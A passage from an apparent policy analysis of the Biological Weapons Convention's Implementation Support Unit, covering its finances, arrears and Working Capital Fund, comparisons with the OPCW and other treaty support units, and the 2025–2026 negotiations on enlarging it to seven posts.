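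In December 2017 a UN finance official told the States Parties that they still owed only about $150,000 in contributions assessed since 2001. BWPP reported that some governments had overpaid or paid early, and that this $623,000 was enough to keep the meetings and the Unit going that year. The arrangement was fragile because advance payments are meant for later costs.

In 2018 the annual meeting lost one of its formal days. Delegates met informally instead, without interpreters, which put delegates who needed interpretation at a disadvantage. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, some countries were many years behind with their payments, and the deficits threatened the Unit as well as the meetings.

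### The Working Capital Fund

The States Parties responded in 2018 with financial measures that included a Working Capital Fund. The fund lends the Convention money while it waits for contributions it can reasonably expect. In November 2019 the fund held roughly $275,000, less than half of what early and excess payments had provided two years before.

By December 2019, the States Parties had paid 98.6 per cent of their 2018 contributions, a better rate than in other recent years, though BWPP notes that some of the money arrived a year late. None of the countries with large debts spoke in that year's discussion of finances. The chair remarked that discussing money took time away from the substance of the Convention.

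In 2022 the Review Conference welcomed the improvement and kept the fund on stricter terms. The Convention must repay anything it borrows within twelve months, from that year's assessed contributions. The UN must review how much the States Parties paid, and when, over the previous three years before it decides what contributions it can reasonably expect. The conference also gave priority to the Unit's staff contracts, so if contributions arrive late, the fund should cover those contracts before anything else.

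The fund protects the Unit against late payment but much less against non-payment. A loan from the fund must be repaid even if the missing contribution never arrives, and the money would then have to come from other states' payments. The fund also depends on donors. The conference considered financing it from assessed contributions, which would have made it more predictable, but decided to keep it voluntary. In Working Group discussions in 2024, many delegations raised the Convention's past financial problems, which CBW Events said the fund had "alleviated but not cured". The UN regularly publishes statements of who has paid, and the latest of these is a better source for current arrears than the reports of 2017 or 2019.

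### Voluntary contributions

Assessed contributions pay for the posts and the meetings, while donors pay for much of the Unit's work between meetings. CBW Events noted in 2025 that voluntary contributions fund national and regional workshops on carrying out the Convention. In 2017 Feakes thanked Germany for helping to pay for an update of the electronic platform for CBMs, and Ireland for doing the same for the cooperation database. Both systems serve permanent tasks in the Unit's mandate, but the Unit needed donors' help to keep them up to date.

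UNODA names 17 states that have supported its work on the Convention with money, training material, events or other help. Spain is one of them, despite its reported veto in 2011. The list is incomplete, since it omits the United States, which recently paid for a project on Article VII, the provision on helping states endangered by a breach of the Convention. The Unit and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy used that money to hold a workshop in May 2026 and an exercise in July, and to produce a publication.

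Donors usually choose what their voluntary contributions pay for, which makes this money a poor substitute for staff posts. A government can fund an exercise on Article VII, giving the Unit some temporary capacity to run it, but the next year another government may prefer to fund something else. Only the States Parties together can create a post that does not depend on donors' choices.

### The budget

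The States Parties approve the Convention's costs for several years at a time. In 2022 they approved estimates covering both the meetings and the Unit. The UN issues each country a preliminary assessment before the year begins and a final division of the costs after it ends. UNODA's *Latest Information* includes the preliminary assessment for 2026 and the final figures for 2024.

Older totals are easy to misuse. For example, the United Nations (2010) estimated that servicing two meetings in 2011, a Review Conference year, would cost $2,010,300. That figure is not the Unit's budget and does not indicate its current cost.

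The deadlock in the annual meetings also affects the Convention's finances. In December 2025 the chair pointed to a new report on the financial situation, but delegates did not discuss it. About a dozen delegations spoke about the deadlock that day. According to CBW Events, none explicitly supported Russia's position, and South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the Convention.

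The Unit's mandate and its fourth post run to the end of 2027, but the cost estimates approved in 2022 stop at 2026. The States Parties will still need to approve costs for 2027, most likely when they arrange the Tenth Review Conference. In 2010, the annual meeting received the cost estimate for the following year's conference. The meeting of 14–16 December 2026, which is due to set the dates for 2027, could handle the 2027 costs in the same way. The deadlock need not prevent this, since even the procedural meetings held since 2022 have taken the formal decisions needed for the next year's work.

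## Comparison with the OPCW and proposals to enlarge the Unit

People who want a larger Unit often compare it with the OPCW, the body in The Hague that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two treaties have almost the same number of parties, but the OPCW has more than a hundred times as many staff as the Unit.

| | BWC | OPCW | OPCW compared with BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Parties | 189 | 193 | About the same |
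| Staff | 4 posts | About 500 | About 125 times as many |
| Yearly budget | About $2 million | More than €80 million | More than 40 times as large |

The BWC's budget pays for meetings as well as the Unit. The $2 million total is an estimate based on the BioWeapons Prevention Project's (2025) statement that $600,000 was roughly 30 per cent of the budget. The OPCW figures are rounded, and the exact ones are in its Programme and Budget for 2026–2027.

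The ratio of the OPCW's staff to the Unit's is about three times the ratio of the OPCW's budget to the BWC's. This is partly because the OPCW employs its own lawyers, accountants and recruiters, while the Unit relies on the UN for such services. The BWC also spends much of its money on interpreters, translators and meeting rooms, which do not add to the Unit's headcount. Budgets are therefore the fairer comparison, although people tend to quote the staff ratio.

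Even the budget comparison is little help in judging whether the Unit is too small for its own job. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW and obliges states to declare their chemical activities and accept inspections. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023, and they still visit chemical plants. The Unit has no authority to do any of this, and a larger staff would not give it the right to inspect.

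A better comparison would leave out the OPCW's inspectors and the people who check declarations. An exact division is difficult because many of the other staff support inspections as well as meetings or training, but a rough one is enough. If half of the OPCW's staff worked on verification, the other half would still be about 60 times the size of the Unit's staff of four. If only one in ten did work like the Unit's, such as organizing meetings, arranging cooperation and supporting scientific advisers, that would be about 50 people, or 12 for each of the Unit's posts. Verification therefore explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

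The OPCW also shows that a treaty basis does not end arguments about funding. According to the OPCW (2025), recommendations to its States Parties in 2022 and 2023 described zero nominal growth, a budget that does not rise even to match inflation, as unsustainable. The OPCW's external auditor agreed.

### Other support units

The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are closer comparisons. Neither has an inspectorate, and each has an implementation support unit of a handful of people, housed at the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. The mine ban treaty has some 160 parties and the cluster munitions treaty some 110. Next to these units, the BWC's Unit looks normal in size for a treaty without verification, though it serves more states.

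The other two units also depend on donors, the mine ban unit almost entirely. The cluster munitions unit pays for its work from a trust fund, and auditors check the accounts. The CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a year's work under a plan and budget that the treaty's annual meeting had approved, within a framework for 2021 to 2026. The BWC has lacked this kind of supervision since its own annual meetings stalled. A small unit can evidently work under close supervision by its member states, so the BWC would not need anything like the OPCW to restore that supervision.

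### The draft of October 2025

The most developed plan for enlarging the Unit is in the *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which Meyer, chair of the BWC Working Group, submitted on 1 October 2025. The plan would change how long the Unit lasts and how many people it employs.

Under the draft, the Unit would continue to operate "unless decided otherwise by States Parties". A single state could therefore no longer end the Unit by refusing to renew its mandate, and any state could block a decision to close it. Review Conferences would still examine the Unit's mandate and performance, and the Unit would still report every year.

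The draft ties any decision to end the Unit to wider decisions on the Convention's institutions, including the possible creation of a dedicated organization. It also includes a request that States Parties keep exploring that possibility. This looks like a response to the states that blocked an open-ended mandate in 2022 because they wanted a legally binding measure to replace the Unit. Those states would accept a standing Unit, but the text would state explicitly that something else might replace it.

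Under the draft, each Review Conference would adopt a five-year budget for the Unit, a decision that would still need consensus. If a conference collapsed, the Unit could have a standing mandate but no approved funds.

The draft would make the fourth post permanent and add three more, for a total of seven. The stated reason for the new posts is the work that the two proposed mechanisms and other measures would create, but the draft does not give job titles or divide the tasks among the posts. The table combines the draft's main tasks with funding changes that delegates provisionally agreed in February 2026.

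| Proposal | What the Unit would do | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation mechanism | Advise on project design, check for duplication, monitor results, administer a fund and serve a steering group | States Parties for the steering group's annual meeting; donors for projects |
| Science and technology mechanism | Support a large review group, a committee of up to 25 experts and temporary working groups | States Parties for the committee's experts; both sources for temporary groups |
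| CBM training | Run regular courses and maintain a network of experts who help with reports | Both sources for courses; sponsoring states for the experts |
| Database for Article VII | List the laboratories, teams and equipment that states could offer after an attack | Donors to set it up; States Parties to run it |
| Single online portal | Bring the Convention's databases together | Donors to set it up; States Parties to run it |
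| National implementation | Help governments that ask for support | Contributions of money, goods or expertise from States Parties |
| Group on compliance and verification | Service up to 20 days of meetings a year | States Parties, if financed like the present Working Group |

The cooperation mechanism would change the Unit's work most. A government could submit a project to a steering group of 20 states instead of arranging help directly with a donor. The Unit would advise on the proposal and consult other organizations to avoid duplicate funding. The steering group would put the projects it favoured into one package for the annual Meeting of States Parties to approve. The Unit would also make sure that someone monitored and evaluated each funded project. These are the duties of a small grant-making office, and the Unit would need to train its present staff in them or hire people who already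 had the skills.

The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) records that Meyer based his proposal for the science mechanism's reporting powers on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The mechanism's larger group would report to States Parties every year and give each Review Conference a five-year compilation. The experts would write the assessments, so the Unit would not become a scientific authority, but it would have to organize their work and tell governments when a seat fell vacant.

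### Work, staff and cost

The argument for three more posts assumes that the Unit has more work than it can do, that a shortage of staff is holding it back, and that the posts would cost little. The evidence for each assumption is mixed.

The Unit's work has grown since 2007, and the draft would add more. The proposed verification group and the cooperation steering group would together meet for up to 24 days, not counting the annual meeting or meetings of the science bodies. Supporters of a stronger Convention also expect the work to cover more subjects. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues for measures that cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks from artificial intelligence.

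But most of the work planned for the three new posts is still hypothetical. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reported that delegates disagreed in August 2025 about whether some of the cooperation proposals were new or simply extended existing activities. Some worried about duplicating what other international bodies already do, for example through their laboratory networks. If the States Parties drop the two mechanisms, the reason the draft gives for the three posts largely disappears. The case for keeping the fourth post is stronger because it rests on services the Unit already provides.

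Whether more staff would help the Unit depends on the task. They could plausibly improve the cooperation database and answer more questions about CBMs, but they could not give national contact points more legal power or make governments read each other's reports.

States Parties would pay for the new posts, but the cooperation projects would depend on voluntary donations. The Unit could therefore have officers ready to manage projects but very little money for the projects. India told the Working Group in August 2026 that the cooperation fund had started as a proposal for assessed contributions and became voluntary in the search for consensus, according to CBW Events. Countries that want more cooperation have some reason to see this as an unsatisfactory arrangement, since only the staff would have guaranteed funding.

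The draft proposes a fundraising conference at each Review Conference and a target for the fund. States could base their contributions on the UN scale, but none would be obliged to pay.

The cost is small for most governments. The Unit estimated that a verification group meeting for 20 days a year would cost about $600,000, or about $30,000 a day, excluding extra staff time. The group would replace the present Working Group, whose 15 days would cost about $450,000 at the same rate, so the net increase would be about $150,000. Three more posts in Geneva would add $600,000 a year, on the rough assumption that each costs $200,000.

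Together these increases would raise the yearly budget by nearly 40 per cent, from about $2 million to $2.75 million. A state paying $1,000 a year, which is more than most paid in 2022, would pay less than $400 extra, and one paying $7,000 would pay about $2,600 extra. These figures exclude the costs of the expert committee, the steering group and running the portal, so the true increase would be larger, though still tiny compared with the OPCW's budget.

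The biggest contributors would face a much larger increase, and a late payment by one of them would do much more damage. The United States has a 22 per cent share on the UN scale, so if it failed to pay on time, a budget of $2.75 million would be short by about $600,000, as much as the three posts would cost under the same assumption. The risk of late payment is the best financial argument against enlargement, because the Convention has already lost meeting time to arrears.

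The draft also tries to deal with this. It would add a 5 per cent contingency to the budget, allow payment plans for states at least three years behind, and raise the target for the Working Capital Fund to a full year's costs, currently about $2 million. That is roughly seven times what the fund held in late 2019. Contributions would remain voluntary, so the fund might not reach the target for years. CBW Events reported that in August 2025 delegates were still discussing what to do about states in arrears.

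Cost explains only part of the resistance to enlarging the Unit. States that want a legally binding agreement, as the objectors of 2022 did, may fear that a competent, well-staffed Unit would make it easier to do without one. Iran has long wanted negotiations on compliance, but no public record shows it objecting to the three posts.

Others see modest institutions as a way toward stronger ones. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, called the two mechanisms "the first step towards creating a more solid institutional framework" at the August 2026 session, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reported that when Meyer asked delegations for their priorities a year earlier, the most common answer was to establish both mechanisms. He also asked whether cost should determine the mechanisms' scope.

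Bencini's reading of the draft seems the better one. The draft would set up a group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and to consider options for a dedicated organization. Adding three posts would not settle in advance whether to create that organization. A state could still reasonably doubt that the group would ever finish, given how long the present one has taken.

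### Where the negotiations stand

Delegates have provisionally agreed to enlarge the Unit, but the figure of seven posts is only the chair's proposal. In February 2026 they accepted the paragraph on the Unit's expansion but left the new staff numbers blank, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They could not know how many people the Unit would need until the rest of the document was complete. Guthrie's daily reports from February and August do not mention a separate decision on the standing mandate.

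The newest draft that CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists is Rev.7, a 33-page text dated 27 August 2026. It is a better source for the current wording on the Unit than the October 2025 draft, though nothing in it is final.

Several open disputes would affect what the Unit's new staff could do. At the end of the August session, South Africa reported that delegations had not agreed on the paragraphs about the cooperation fund and its steering group. If the United States succeeds in excluding donors from outside the Convention, the Unit will probably have fewer projects to manage.

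Under the October draft, the annual meeting would hold its general debate, then convene as an advisory group for up to a day and approve the year's cooperation projects. If the present deadlock in the annual meetings continued, the Unit could prepare projects and never receive permission to start them.

Some delegations want the annual meeting to have wider powers, partly so that a failed Review Conference would not halt the mechanisms for five years. Russia is among those resisting. On 21 August, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, it accepted a paragraph on replacing members of the science committee, except for the words that would have let the annual meeting take part. Delegates agreed instead that States Parties could meet "informally" to fill a vacancy. Pakistan explained that they could do this online and avoid the cost of a formal meeting. This is a workable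 way to fill one seat, but it is much less clear that an informal meeting could approve a year's spending.

CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. The United States also has reservations about particular paragraphs, so a change of position by Iran and Russia would not be enough for an agreement. Disputes over trade restrictions and verification also affect the Unit indirectly, because any of them could block the whole report.

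Bencini warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thought that many States Parties would then refuse to spend another four years on similar talks. Some individual delegates had begun to wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, might be a better forum. Such a move would take some of the most important work away from the Convention and weaken the case for a larger Unit.

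The Working Group's last scheduled session, due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, opened with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He said the Convention lacked a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated cooperation mechanism and a way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

If the Working Group adopts its report, the Tenth Review Conference must still approve the new posts, unless States Parties call a Special Conference sooner. Meyer wants the report written so that the Review Conference can put parts of it into effect immediately, instead of starting another process that might last until 2032. If the group does not adopt a report, the Review Conference can still renew the Unit's mandate and keep the fourth post, but it will have to negotiate both without an agreed recommendation.
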